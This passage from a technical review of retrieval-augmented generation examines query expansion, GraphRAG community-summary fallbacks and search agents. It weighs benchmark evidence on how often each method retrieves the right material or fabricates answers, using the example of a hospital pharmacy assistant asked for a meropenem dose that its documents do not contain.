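| Natural Questions | BM25 | +7.42 | +9.44 | +3.77 | +3.80 |
| Natural Questions | Contriever | −2.34 | +2.52 | +0.55 | +2.16 |
| TriviaQA | BM25 | +3.18 | +3.93 | +1.63 | +1.66 |
| TriviaQA | Contriever | −1.92 | +0.34 | +0.07 | +1.10 |
| MS MARCO | BM25 | −1.13 | +4.00 | +0.01 | +1.79 |
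| MS MARCO | Contriever | −14.10 | −8.24 | −7.13 | −3.39 |
| BioASQ | BM25 | +1.55 | +1.09 | +2.91 | +1.47 |
| BioASQ | Contriever | −10.02 | −1.89 | −5.67 | −0.40 |

In seven of the eight rows, Query2doc did worse on questions the model could not answer. The exception was BM25 on BioASQ, where it helped slightly more when the answer was unknown. Abe and colleagues conclude that a lack of knowledge matters more in general domains than in specialised ones, but their figures support this only for BM25. With Contriever, the gap between known and unknown answers was largest on BioASQ of the four datasets, at 8.1 points.

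The two groups also had different baseline scores. On BioASQ, Contriever without expansion scored 46.43 on the unknown questions and 32.46 on the known ones, so the unknown questions were easier to search for and their score had further to fall. Rare technical names might explain why the questions a small model couldn't answer were easier to search for, since such a name could be unfamiliar to the model but make the right document easy to find. Even relative to the baselines, Query2doc reduced the score more on unknown questions, by about a fifth, than on known ones, by about a twentieth.

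A model can improve retrieval even when it doesn't know the answer. On Natural Questions, Query2doc raised BM25's score by 7.42 points on questions the model answered incorrectly, presumably because the generated passage still contained useful vocabulary. On MS MARCO questions that the model could not answer, Query2doc and the keyword method improved BM25 results for "how" questions but not for "what" and "who" questions. Abe and colleagues attribute this difference to names. An invented answer to a "who" question usually contains a name, and search methods give names a lot of weight, so a wrong name harms retrieval more than a slightly wrong description of a procedure. A wrong drug name could harm retrieval in a pharmacy system in the same way.

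Paraphrasing was the most robust method when the model lacked knowledge, because a model can reword a question without knowing the answer. It still lowered Contriever's score on BioASQ by 5.67 points, so it carries some risk with embedding search.

Query expansion can also hurt retrieval when a question is ambiguous. "MS" on a hospital chart can mean morphine sulphate, magnesium sulphate or multiple sclerosis, and if the model writes a passage about one of them, the search is less likely to find documents about the others. On questions about names shared by several subjects, Query2doc lowered Contriever's recall@100 by 17.0 points when the name had two or three meanings and by 25.5 when it had four or more. The expansions generally favoured the best-known meaning.

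Both models in these tests are small and old by the standards of 2026. A newer model would answer more of the questions correctly, but mostly those whose answers have been published. A hospital's own protocols are not in the model's training data, and staff often need to ask about them.

### Whether the model already knew the evidence

Yoon and colleagues suspected that invented passages work because models repeat text from their training data. Test collections often draw on Wikipedia and other public text included in that data, so a model may be reproducing the evidence that the search is supposed to find.

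The experiments used three fact-checking datasets and seven language models. For each claim, the model wrote a passage, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the true evidence supported any sentence in it. It found a supported sentence for 27.6% to 83.5% of claims, depending on the model, method and dataset. On average, Query2doc and HyDE beat plain search only on those claims, and they mostly scored below it on the rest.

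On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, plain Contriever search had a recall@5 of 55.1% over all the claims. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the HyDE passages, recall was 68.4% for the 59% of claims whose passages contained the evidence and 50.8% for the rest. This comparison does not show whether HyDE harmed the second group, because the paper does not give plain search's score for that group alone. Plain search may also have done worse on the second group, since familiar facts are probably both easier to find and more likely to be in a model's memory. If plain search scored 50.8% on the second group, it must have scored about 58% on the first, and HyDE did no harm. If it scored about 45% on the second group and 62% on the first, HyDE helped both about equally.

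The study therefore shows only that good results and prior knowledge are correlated, and Yoon and colleagues do not claim that one causes the other. Abe and colleagues' results are stronger evidence on this point because they report a separate starting score for each group. Together, these studies give a hospital reason to doubt that gains measured on public text will carry over to its unpublished protocols.

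### Strong search engines and the weight of the question

Query expansion tends to help weak search methods more than strong ones. *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection* (Jaiswal, Uprety and Tiwari, 2026) describes a 2024 comparison by Weller and colleagues that found this across many methods and datasets. A strong search method already ranks the right documents near the top, so the added text mostly brings in wrong ones.

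Jaiswal and colleagues' own results follow the pattern. Averaged over their six collections, Query2doc raised BM25's nDCG@10 by 7.4 points but lowered SPLADE's by about 6 points. SPLADE, a neural method stronger than BM25, learns which words to add and how to weight them. Its score rose on only one collection, by 0.1 points.

Much of the harm may come from the way a program combines the question with the invented text. Sun and Surdeanu (2026), in *Query Expansion Is More Than Generation*, saved each expansion once and changed only how it entered the search. With a strong embedding model and 14 datasets, plain search had an average nDCG@10 of 0.539. Searching with HyDE's invented passage alone lowered it to 0.489. Sun and Surdeanu then embedded the question and the same passage separately and blended them:

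$$\hat{q}=(1-\alpha)\,q+\alpha z$$

Here *q* and *z* are the embeddings of the question and the passage, scaled to equal length. With α set to 0.15, a value chosen on separate data, the score was 0.549.

A small α limits the damage that a bad passage can do. If one document outscores another by some margin on similarity to the question, the invented passage can reverse their order only if the second document is ahead on similarity to the passage by more than (1 − α)/α times that margin. That ratio is 5.7 when α is 0.15 and 1 when the question and passage have equal weight, as in HyDE with one invented passage. In Sun and Surdeanu's test, the blend turned a loss of 5 points against plain search into a gain of 1. That is a good reason to keep the original question in the search, but the gain is small given that it requires running a language model on every question.

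### Checking the added words against the documents

Another way to limit the damage is to base the expansion on the documents themselves. Corpus-grounded expansion starts with an ordinary search and passes the top results to a language model. In CSQE, for example, the model picks out key sentences from those results and the program adds them to the query. In MILL, the model writes passages, and the program then checks the written and retrieved texts against each other. Both are forms of pseudo-relevance feedback in which a language model helps choose the words to add.

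Jaiswal and colleagues propose a filter that gives each candidate word or phrase *t* a score:

$$s(t)=\gamma(t)-\lambda\,\rho(t)\,(1-\gamma(t))+\mu\,\text{freq}(t)$$

Here γ measures how well the top search results support the term, and ρ measures how often the model still produces the term across several altered versions of the question. The share of repeated attempts at the original question that produce the term is freq, and λ and μ are weights. The filter therefore penalises terms that the model produces whatever the question and that the documents do not support. It then selects a small set of supported terms that together relate to as many of the top results as possible.

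The paper measured the effect by counting the added terms that no relevant document supports. On average, HyDE added 57.5 unsupported terms per question, Query2doc 27.8, CSQE 7.9 and MILL 7.5. The filter reduced the number to 4.3 according to the paper's text, or 4.8 according to its table.

The paper concludes that the filter does not measurably reduce ranking quality. Over the four collections pooled for its statistical tests, nDCG@10 was 0.403 with the filter and 0.411 with Query2doc, a small but statistically significant difference. However, plain search scored 0.410 on the same collections, so expansion had produced almost no gain for the filter to lose. Where expansion did help, the filter lost about half the gain, raising BM25's average score over all six collections by 3.9 points, compared with 7.4 for Query2doc. With SPLADE, expansion lowered scores on average, and the filter reduced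 that loss from about 6 points to about 4. The filter is also slower, taking 11 seconds per question compared with 4 for Query2doc.

The pharmacy example suggests why a filter might lose useful words. The nurse's first search fails because the question doesn't contain the word "haemofiltration". If none of the top results contains it either, a filter that looks for exact words will delete it from the expansion, even though it is the one word that would have found the protocol. Grounding an expansion in the first results makes it safer, but also makes it depend on a search that may already have failed.

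### Tests in astronomy and medicine

Results from specialist systems in 2026 are mixed. In *AstroGenesis*, Sahakyan, Khachatryan and colleagues (2026) tested HyDE in an assistant that searches about 21,000 papers on blazars, which are galaxies with a jet pointing towards Earth. For 209 questions that each came from one paper, HyDE lowered nDCG@10 from 0.677 to 0.586. For 154 questions that needed several papers, it raised the share of relevant papers in the large initial pool from 92.0% to 94.3%, but the final ranking did not improve. They suggest that HyDE produces something like an abstract, whereas the search engine searches passages from the body of each paper. They left HyDE out of the working system.

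Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues (2026) at the University of Aveiro used HyDE in the 2026 round of the BioASQ competition, where systems search the biomedical literature. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* reports their scores in mean average precision, which is higher when relevant documents rank near the top. In the third batch of questions, their two HyDE systems scored 0.160 and 0.142, below the 0.189 of their BM25 system. In the fourth batch, they also entered a hybrid of BM25 and embedding search, which scored 0.196 with HyDE and 0.116 without it. HyDE greatly improved the hybrid, but only to about the level of BM25 alone, a much simpler system that scored 0.195.

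In medicine, whether better search results led to better answers depended on the model answering the questions. In *Ruling Out to Rule In*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a 72-billion-parameter model write the expansions and three much smaller models answer multiple-choice questions from the retrieved passages. The table shows the average accuracy over three medical tests.

| Answering model | Plain search | HyDE | Query2doc | CSQE |
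|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38.2% | 47.7% | 47.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.0% | 48.1% | 53.2% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.9% | 54.7% | 55.6% | 63.8% |

HyDE raised one model's score by 9.5 points and lowered the other two models' scores by 4.9 and 6.2 points. Some of these differences may have little to do with search. Several scores on BioASQ's yes/no questions were well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that some models had trouble with the question format.

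One test question shows how a reasonable guess can mislead. A 65-year-old man has tremor, stiffness and a shuffling walk, and an antiviral drug relieves his symptoms. The correct choice is amantadine, originally an antiviral and now a treatment for Parkinson's disease. The invented passage correctly described Parkinson's disease but named levodopa, the standard treatment, and did not mention antivirals. The search returned case reports, mostly about medicines that had caused similar symptoms, and the answering model chose ribavirin, a different antiviral.

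To fix this, Kim and colleagues have a model write a second passage about the most plausible wrong answer, then rank documents by their similarity to the first passage minus their similarity to the second. This brings back the subtraction in Rocchio's formula, but with model-written passages instead of documents marked by a user. The method found passages about amantadine for this question and had the highest average accuracy with all three models. However, the model that wrote the passages could see the answer options, which a nurse's question would not include.

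*HYPER* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a search is based on a wrong guess. The model first picks a likely answer and then writes three searches: one for support for that answer, one for facts that separate it from its rivals, and one for the meaning of the main clues in the question. The model that writes the final answer does not see the first guess. The table shows accuracy over 9,448 pairs, each consisting of one medical question and one model.

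| Method | First guess right (6,888 pairs) | First guess wrong (2,560 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 88.9% | 35.7% |
| Plain search | 85.5% | 39.3% |
| Several paraphrases of the question | 86.2% | 41.9% |
| Searches based on the guess | 91.9% | 39.8% |

Basing the search on a guess helped considerably when the guess was right. When the guess was wrong, the method was about as accurate as plain search and slightly less accurate than paraphrasing. This agrees with Abe and colleagues' finding that paraphrases depend less on what the model knows. The final answer repeated the guess in 41.3% of the cases where it was wrong. These repeated errors cannot all be attributed to the search, because a model that guesses wrongly once may well do so again without any documents.

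### Questions with no answer in the documents

These experiments measure how well query expansion fixes retrieval misses. They provide little evidence about cases where the answer is absent, because nearly all of their test questions have a relevant document to find. Yoon and colleagues excluded claims without known evidence, and Sahakyan and colleagues dropped 36 of their 200 multi-paper questions because no paper was relevant enough. Both choices make sense in a test of ranking, but they remove the questions that a specialist system should decline to answer. Abe and colleagues call an answer unknown when the model does not know it, not when the documents lack it.

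Training the model to write better expansions does not by itself fill this gap. Chang and colleagues mention methods that train a model to rewrite questions, using feedback from the answering model or rewards for individual steps. If the reward depends on finding a relevant document, the model can't learn from a question that has none.

The medical exam questions come closest to testing what happens when the sources lack the answer. They were not written from the textbooks that the program searches, so some probably have no answer there. GPT-4.1, which was given the correct answers, rated 60.7% of the passage sets from plain search as useless for choosing the answer, compared with 50.8% of those from HyDE. Across the ten search methods that Chang and colleagues compared, unhelpful passages made the answers worse. On one exam, accuracy with such passages was 5.7 points lower than the same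 models' accuracy on the same questions without search. But the models always had to choose an option, so the results do not show whether they would otherwise have declined to answer.

Query expansion could make a system less likely to decline. An invented answer about meropenem and haemofiltration will retrieve passages that look even more like an answer than those from a plain search. Models declined less often in Rayeed and colleagues' tests when they were given partial answers, and expansion may well retrieve more pages that contain them. Expansion could also make a minimum score for passages less effective. An invented passage is likely to resemble the documents more closely than a short question does, so a cut-off chosen for plain search may accept too many passages.

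Even a small increase in fabrication would matter. Suppose expansion recovers 50 of the pharmacy's roughly 150 retrieval misses, and the assistant, which used to decline those questions, now gets 45 right and 5 wrong. If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and declining scores 0, the gain is 25 points. Seven extra fabrications among the 200 questions whose answers are absent would lose 28 points, more than cancelling the gain. None of the experiments above could detect that increase, which is only 3.5 percentage points. A hospital could check for it by removing the relevant passages for a set of questions, running the assistant with and without expansion, and comparing how often it declines.

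## Experiments on falling back to community summaries

Rewording a search helps only if some passage contains the answer. If none turns up, the system can use a broader view of the same knowledge base. The best-known way to build one is GraphRAG, which Edge, Trinh and colleagues at Microsoft described in *From Local to Global* (2024). They designed it for questions about a whole collection, such as "What are the main themes in the dataset?", which no single passage answers. Its summaries can also serve as a fallback when a search for something specific fails.

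### How GraphRAG builds its summaries

The work happens during indexing, before anyone asks a question:

1. The program splits the documents into chunks. Edge and colleagues used 600 tokens per chunk, a token being a word or part of a word.
2. A language model lists the entities in each chunk and the relationships between them, with a short description of each. From the pharmacy's files it might extract "meropenem", "kidney failure" and the fact that the first needs a lower dose in the second. The program then asks the model whether it missed any entities and, if so, has it try again.
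3. The program merges these lists into a knowledge graph. Entities with the same name become one node, and a relationship that turns up repeatedly becomes a heavier link.
4. The Leiden algorithm divides the graph into communities of closely linked entities, then divides each community into smaller ones until no further split is possible.
5. A language model writes a summary of each community, starting with the smallest.

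The Leiden algorithm looks for a division with high modularity, which measures how many more links fall inside communities than chance would put there:

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left[A_{ij}-\frac{k_ik_j}{2m}\right]\delta(\sigma_i,\sigma_j)$$

Here *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if entities *i* and *j* are linked and 0 otherwise, *k*ᵢ is the number of links *i* has, and *m* is the number of links in the graph. The term δ is 1 if the two entities are in the same community and 0 otherwise. In a graph with 1,000 links, two entities with ten links each would have 0.05 links between them on average by chance, so a real link between them is a good reason to group them.

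Detail can disappear in the last step. For the smallest communities, the program gives the model the descriptions of the best-connected entities first and stops at a length limit. For larger communities, it replaces long descriptions with the shorter summaries from the level below. A drug's dose for one unusual group of patients is likely to be among the first details lost.

The graph may also help with the pharmacy's retrieval miss. Edge and colleagues merged only entities with identical names, so "haemofiltration" and "continuous dialysis" would be separate nodes. But they note that duplicates usually end up in the same community, whose summary could connect the two terms.

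### Local and global search

Local search starts from the entities that best match the question. It collects their relationships, the original passages that mention them and the summaries of the small communities around them. A model then answers from this material.

Global search uses community summaries instead of individual entities. The program shuffles all the summaries at one level and divides them into batches. A model writes a partial answer from each batch and rates its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The program discards partial answers rated 0, sorts the rest from highest to lowest and passes as many as fit in the context window to the model, which merges them into a final answer.

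*ArchRAG* (2025) criticises both modes for retrieving at only one level of detail. A fallback would connect them by moving up to the community that contains the question's entities when those entities lead to no answer, and then perhaps to a larger community. Edge and colleagues suggested moving up and down the levels as future work.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *ReTAG*. A model assigns each question to a topic with its own set of summaries, and if no topic fits, the system uses the general summaries. They warn that general summaries can miss details because each has to cover so much.

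### The original evaluation

The 2024 evaluation tested global search on about 1 million tokens of podcast transcripts and 1.7 million tokens of news articles. For each collection, a language model invented five types of user, five tasks for each user and five questions for each task, 125 in all. It was told to avoid questions that depended on specific low-level facts. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers, and a language model compared them in pairs.

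GraphRAG had win rates of 72% to 79% against ordinary embedding search for comprehensiveness, and 62% to 81% for diversity of perspectives. Embedding search gave the more direct answers, with win rates of 54% to 65%. The cost of a GraphRAG answer depended on the level of summary:

| Text read for each question | Podcasts: units | Podcasts: tokens | News: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-level summaries | 34 | 26,657 | 39,770 |
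| High-level summaries | 367 | 225,756 | 352,641 |
| Intermediate summaries | 969 | 565,720 | 980,898 |
| Low-level summaries | 1,310 | 746,100 | 1,140,266 |
| All the source text | 1,669 | 1,014,611 | 1,707,694 |

As a check on the judge, Edge and colleagues counted the factual claims in each answer. GraphRAG's answers averaged 32 to 34 claims, and those from embedding search averaged 25 to 27. But they did not check whether the claims were true, so a fabricated claim would have made an answer look more comprehensive. They acknowledge that comparing fabrication rates would have strengthened the study. Using a language model as the judge is another weakness, because its verdict on two summaries can depend heavily on which one it reads first, as Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) showed in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*. Edge and colleagues' evaluation is reasonable evidence that GraphRAG gives broad answers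 to broad questions, but it provides almost no evidence about how GraphRAG performs when the sources lack the answer.

### What a summary can offer the nurse

When the nurse asks for the dose of meropenem in continuous dialysis, local search finds a node for the drug and perhaps one for dialysis, but nothing that gives the dose. The system then moves up to a community about carbapenems, the family of antibiotics that includes meropenem. That community's summary might explain that the kidneys clear these drugs, that patients with weak kidneys usually need less, and that too much can cause seizures.

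These cautions are useful because they warn the nurse not to assume the ordinary dose is safe. But a model wrote the summary from the same documents, none of which contains the dose. If the answer includes a figure for meropenem in continuous dialysis, it must have come from another drug or group of patients, from a model's training data, or from a guess.

Several features of the method make such a figure more likely. A community summary puts facts about related entities side by side, so the dialysis dose of a different antibiotic may appear next to the advice about meropenem. The rating step may not remove this material, because general cautions are somewhat helpful and the program discards only partial answers rated 0. Rayeed and colleagues found that models declined less often when a page named only the broader family of diseases, which suggests that such material can encourage an answer.

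Global search also gives the model many opportunities to make this mistake. With the 8,000-token limit in the original evaluation, the podcast collection needs at least 4 batches at the top level and 94 at the lowest. Suppose each batch independently has a 2% chance of producing a plausible but unsupported partial answer. The chance of getting at least one such answer is then about 8% at the top level and 85% at the lowest.

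The original prompts add to the risk by telling the model to "incorporate any relevant general knowledge", although they also tell it to admit when it does not know the answer and to make nothing up. A model could follow the first instruction by adding a dose from memory beside a reference to a genuine summary. For the nurse's question, the fallback should give the general cautions, state that they include no dose for this patient, and refer the question to a pharmacist.

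When an entity search fails, a system sometimes should not fall back to community summaries. The extraction step can miss an entity that is in the documents, so the search can fail even though a passage has the answer. In one graph that Han and colleagues built from text, only about 66% of the entities that answered the test questions were present. Searching the original passages before the summaries would catch some of these cases.

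### Tests on specialist documents

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, built a benchmark, GraphRAG-Bench, to find out when graphs help. It uses old novels and US cancer-treatment guidelines, with questions at four levels of difficulty. The table shows accuracy scores for answers written by GPT-4o-mini. "Plain search" means ordinary retrieval with re-ranking.

| Task | Novels: plain search | Novels: Microsoft GraphRAG | Guidelines: plain search | Guidelines: Microsoft GraphRAG |
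|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact | 60.9 | 49.3 | 64.7 | 38.6 |
| Complex reasoning | 42.9 | 50.9 | 58.6 | 47.0 |
| Summarising | 51.3 | 64.4 | 65.8 | 41.9 |
| Creative writing | 38.3 | 39.1 | 60.6 | 53.1 |

GraphRAG helped with reasoning and summarising on the novels, but on the medical guidelines it scored lower than plain search on every task. Unlike most studies of GraphRAG, this one also scored the retrieved text. For factual questions on the guidelines, plain search found 87.8% of the necessary evidence and GraphRAG found 38.1%. For the relevance of the retrieved text, plain search scored 64.7 and GraphRAG scored 5.7. Much of the problem therefore arose during retrieval.

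Using a graph did not in itself make results worse. HippoRAG 2, which uses a graph to choose original passages, scored 66.3 on medical facts and 62.0 on medical reasoning, slightly better than plain search. Its graph was much denser than Microsoft's, with an average of 13.3 links per entity compared with 1.8. Either the original passages or the denser graph might explain why it did better than Microsoft's system, but for a question about a dose, it seems safer to use a graph to find passages than to replace them with summaries.

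Global search was also expensive. On the medical set it used an average of about 333,000 tokens per question, roughly 350 times as many as plain search without re-ranking. Local search used about 40,000. (The paper's text gives a maximum of 40,000 for global search, which conflicts with its table.)

Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing accuracy and hallucination of LLMs in Alzheimer's disease research*, tested whether more detailed levels of community summaries improve answers. They indexed 50 papers and collected 70 questions from Alzheimer's researchers. They then compared GPT-4o using global search with GPT-4o on its own, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. Global search won more than half of the comparisons for comprehensiveness, diversity and helping the reader understand the topic. They found no major difference between community levels.

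The papers yielded 67 summaries at the top level, 298 at the next and 444 below that. Assuming 500 tokens per summary, Xu and colleagues estimated that using all three levels instead of only the top one would add about $0.90 per question. For broad questions, a system may lose little by using only the top level. That conclusion does not extend to questions about doses, because the judge compared qualities such as breadth and clarity and did not check whether particular figures were correct. The study also did not compare global search with ordinary retrieval, so the benefit may have come simply from having access to the papers.

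Xu and colleagues point out two other drawbacks that would matter in a hospital. An answer from global search can be traced only to a cluster of papers, so a nurse who followed a reference would reach a summary rather than the page of a protocol. Adding documents to Microsoft's system also requires reindexing the whole collection. Until that happens, the summaries may describe a protocol the hospital has replaced.

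*MED-COPILOT* is the medical test most favourable to community summaries. Chen, Patil and colleagues (2026) built a graph from 118 World Health Organization guidelines and 525 from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. The system embeds the community summaries alongside the original recommendations, so a question can retrieve a whole group of related guidelines. Each item keeps a link to its source.

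With GPT-4.1-mini, guideline retrieval raised accuracy from 84.6% to 87.0% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and from 86.8% to 95.2% on the clinical part of MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Standard retrieval scored 88.5% and 88.7%, so the graph did slightly worse on MedQA and much better on MMLU. The full system, which also retrieves the records of similar patients, reached 91.2% and 97.1%. All of these questions are multiple-choice and have a correct option, so the results cannot show how the system behaves when the guidelines lack the answer. Chen and colleagues also warn that turning guidelines into a graph may remove context from the full text.

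### Too few communities, or unstable ones

Falling back to community summaries can fail when there are too few communities. Kabra, Paliwal and Hanawal (2026), in *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG*, used GraphRAG to turn published reports on cyberattacks into plans for detecting the attackers, indexing each report separately. When a report produced fewer than three or four communities, global search could return a 75-character error message instead of a plan. This happened with five of the seven reports in their second run. Three of those five had yielded full plans in the first run, which used a different method of extracting text from the PDF files, so small changes in preparation may determine whether the search works.

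Their automatic scoring partly hid the failure, because its minimum marks gave even a near-empty plan 16 points out of 100. Kabra and colleagues propose switching to local search whenever global search output is too short. This is the reverse of the fallback the pharmacy would use, and they have not yet built it.

An error message is safer for a patient than an invented dose, but it is not a sound way of declining, because whether it appears depends on the size and shape of the graph, not on whether the documents contain the answer. A clinic with only a few short protocols might get error messages for questions that its documents answer.

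Even a large graph may not divide into communities in a stable way. Hossain and Sarıyüce (2026), in *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG*, prove that a graph whose entities mostly have few links can have an enormous number of nearly equally good divisions. If *n*₍≤*d*₎ is the number of entities with at most *d* links, then at least

$$2^{\,n_{\le d}/(d+1)}$$

divisions come within ε of the highest possible modularity, for any ε greater than *d*(2 + *k̄*)/2*m*, where *k̄* is the average number of links per entity. Take a graph with 1,000 entities and 1,000 links, in which 600 entities have a single link. At least 2³⁰⁰ divisions would then come within about 0.002 of the best score.

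The Leiden algorithm can choose different ones of these divisions depending on its random starting point. If the pharmacy indexed the same files twice, meropenem might be in a different community each time, and the same question could lead to different summaries. Hossain and Sarıyüce also observe that very small communities usually receive low helpfulness ratings and often drop out of the final answer, which could affect drugs that the files rarely mention.

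They recommend replacing Leiden with k-core decomposition, which repeatedly removes the entities with the fewest links and always gives the same result for the same graph. In a check of 25 questions per dataset, the cited records supported about 89% of the claims in answers from both methods. They attribute the rest to records that the answers cited only as "+more", which the check left out. Stable communities would make the fallback more predictable, but their summaries would still lack any dose that is missing from the documents.

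### Tests on absent answers

Han and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about that case. They used MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about news articles. For some questions the articles lack the answer, and the correct response is that the information is insufficient. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

| Search method | Inference questions correct | Comparison questions correct | Questions about time correct | Unanswerable questions declined |
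|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding search | 92.2% | 57.6% | 30.7% | 96.0% |
| GraphRAG local search | 86.9% | 60.6% | 50.6% | 80.1% |
| GraphRAG global search | 89.3% | 64.0% | 53.3% | 19.3% |
| Graph relationships only | 55.8% | 22.6% | 18.7% | 98.7% |

Global search had the highest average accuracy on the answerable questions and by far the worst record on the unanswerable ones. This difference probably comes from the retrieved text, because the researchers saved what each method retrieved and used the same procedure to generate all the answers. The system in the last row, which retrieved only bare relationships from a graph, declined nearly all the unanswerable questions but failed on most of the answerable ones, so a high rate of declining is not enough by itself.

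Applied to the pharmacy's 800 answerable and 200 unanswerable questions, with equal weight for the three answerable types, these rates give the following totals:

| Search method | Correct answers | Fabricated answers to the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding search | 481 | 8 |
| GraphRAG local search | 528 | 40 |
| GraphRAG global search | 551 | 161 |

Replacing ordinary search with global search would add 70 correct answers and 153 fabricated ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on *c*, the number of correct answers needed to make up for one wrong one. If both systems declined every answerable question they didn't get right, global search would be better only when *c* was below about 0.46. If they answered all those questions wrongly instead, the limit would be about 0.84. For drug doses, *c* is far higher than either value. Replacing ordinary search with local search is a better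 trade-off, adding 47 correct answers and 32 fabricated ones.

Trying local search first would not stop the system from answering unanswerable questions, because any question that local search declined would pass to global search. Global search answered about 81% of the unanswerable questions. If it performed the same way as a fallback, the combined system would decline at most about 19% of them, even if local search declined them all.

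A larger model might decline more often. The test also selected summaries by their similarity to the question, whereas the original method has a model rate every batch, which might filter out some unhelpful material. However, *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) also found low rates of declining with a different model. With GraphRAG's default prompt, GPT-4o-mini declined only 12.66% of unanswerable questions. The version whose prompt restricted the model to the retrieved information declined more often and was the only graph-based version to outperform the baseline without a graph, but every rate in the comparison was below 50%.

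Removing the instruction to use general knowledge therefore seems sensible, but that alone would not make the fallback safe. Neither study used a specialist knowledge base or a system that turns to summaries only after an entity search fails, so they did not measure how often a pharmacy's fallback would invent a dose.

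## Experiments on repeated search, other sources and the model's own memory

Community summaries cannot supply a dose that the documents lack. The system can instead search again in a different way or turn to another source. Either choice needs a judgement about what the first search returned, which turns a single search into a loop:

1. Search for passages or facts.
2. Judge whether the results support an answer.
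3. If they do, answer.
4. If they do not, change the query or the source and search again.
5. After a set number of attempts, stop and either decline or pass the question to a person.

Several of the systems below lack the last step and answer from whatever the final search returns.

### Two early designs

*Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) put a small, separate model between the search and the answer. This evaluator scores each retrieved document against the question. In the original system it was a fine-tuned version of T5-large, an older language model, and its scores ran from −1 to 1, according to *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026). The scores lead to one of three actions:

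- **Correct:** at least one document scores above an upper threshold. The program cuts the documents into short strips, removes the irrelevant ones and joins up the rest.
- **Incorrect:** every document scores below a lower threshold. The program discards them all and searches the web.
- **Ambiguous:** the scores fall in between. The program combines the trimmed documents with web results.

On the PopQA questions, the thresholds were 0.59 and −0.99. The lower one is almost at the bottom of the scale, so the program discards its own documents only if the evaluator gives every one of them close to the lowest possible score.

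That would rarely happen with the meropenem question. The near misses in the pharmacy's files are closely related to it, and any of them could score above 0.59. The program would then choose "Correct" without searching elsewhere, because the evaluator measures relevance, not whether the answer is there. All three actions also end in an answer, so the program cannot decline to answer. Some later accounts simplify the design. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sends ambiguous cases to the web as well, so a hospital using this version would go outside its own protocols more often.

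*Self-RAG* (2023) instead trained the model that writes the answer to do the judging too. The model produces special markers among its ordinary words. One marker indicates whether to search. The others record the model's judgements of whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports what the model has just written fully, partly or not at all, and whether the response is useful.

A second model, the critic, inserted these markers into more than 150,000 training examples in advance, so the finished system runs without it. According to *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026), which used Self-RAG as a baseline, the system retrieves up to ten passages, processes them in parallel and uses the markers to choose among possible continuations. If the model decides not to search, it writes from what it learned in training. If all ten passages are related to the question but don't answer it, the system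 still answers with the best continuation unless the developer adds a minimum standard.

### Search agents in 2026

A search agent is a language model that reasons about a question, writes a query, reads the results, and then decides whether to search again or answer. In *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*, Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested whether this repeated search makes a knowledge graph unnecessary. They gave the same agents either ordinary embedding search or one of five graph-based methods.

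Search-o1 searches when it needs more information during its reasoning and condenses the results into notes. GraphSearch splits the question into smaller ones, checks the collected evidence and adds questions if something is missing. Search-R1, which uses embedding search, and Graph-R1, which searches a graph, were trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to search. The table averages the published scores over three general-knowledge datasets and three "multi-hop" datasets, whose questions combine facts from several documents. An answer counts as correct if it contains the expected one.

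| Method | General: embedding search | General: best graph | Multi-hop: embedding search | Multi-hop: best graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, no agent | 45.8% | 46.3% | 25.2% | 52.4% |
| Search-o1 | 40.8% | 42.0% | 25.3% | 46.9% |
| GraphSearch | 54.4% | 59.5% | 33.0% | 64.6% |
| Search-R1 or Graph-R1 | 48.6% | 49.7% | 27.9% | 53.5% |

Repeated search did not help by itself. With embedding search, Search-o1, which searches repeatedly, scored 5 points lower than a single search on general questions and about the same on multi-hop ones. GraphSearch, which plans its searches and checks the evidence, improved all four averages.

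The graph still helped when agents did the searching. Its lead on multi-hop questions was 27.2 points with a single search and averaged 26.6 points with the two untrained agents (21.6 with Search-o1 and 31.6 with GraphSearch). The graph scores use the best of the five methods on each dataset, chosen after the results were known, so they somewhat overstate the graph's advantage. The model was also small, Qwen 2.5 7B, and the gap was slightly narrower with a 32-billion-parameter version.

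More searching cannot fix every failure. On HotpotQA, a multi-hop dataset, Search-o1 with embedding search averaged 2.2 searches per question and had 79% recall, but only about 34% of its answers were correct. Many of the errors therefore seem to have occurred after the search.

The benchmark does not test what an agent does when the answer is absent. Agents get no credit for declining, and the trained agents were rewarded for correct answers in the right format. Kalai and colleagues' argument implies that such rewards teach an agent to guess when it finds nothing.

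### Rules for trying again

Simpler systems follow fixed rules, whose triggers are easier to examine. In *Democratizing GraphRAG*, Wang (2026) built a search that starts from the entities in a question and spreads through a graph linking entities to passages. If the program recognises no entity, a fallback rule starts the search from the passage that BM25, the word-based method, ranks first. The program recognised no entity in 6.7% of questions in the HotpotQA dataset and 7.5% in 2WikiMultiHopQA.

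The rule raised recall@10 from 0.464 to 0.500 on HotpotQA and from 0.357 to 0.392 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Without it, recall was zero on questions with no recognised entity, so these gains imply that the rule raised recall on those questions to about half. That is a good result for a simple rule, but it affected only a small share of questions, and the search remained much weaker than BM25 alone, which scored 0.742 and 0.643 over all the questions.

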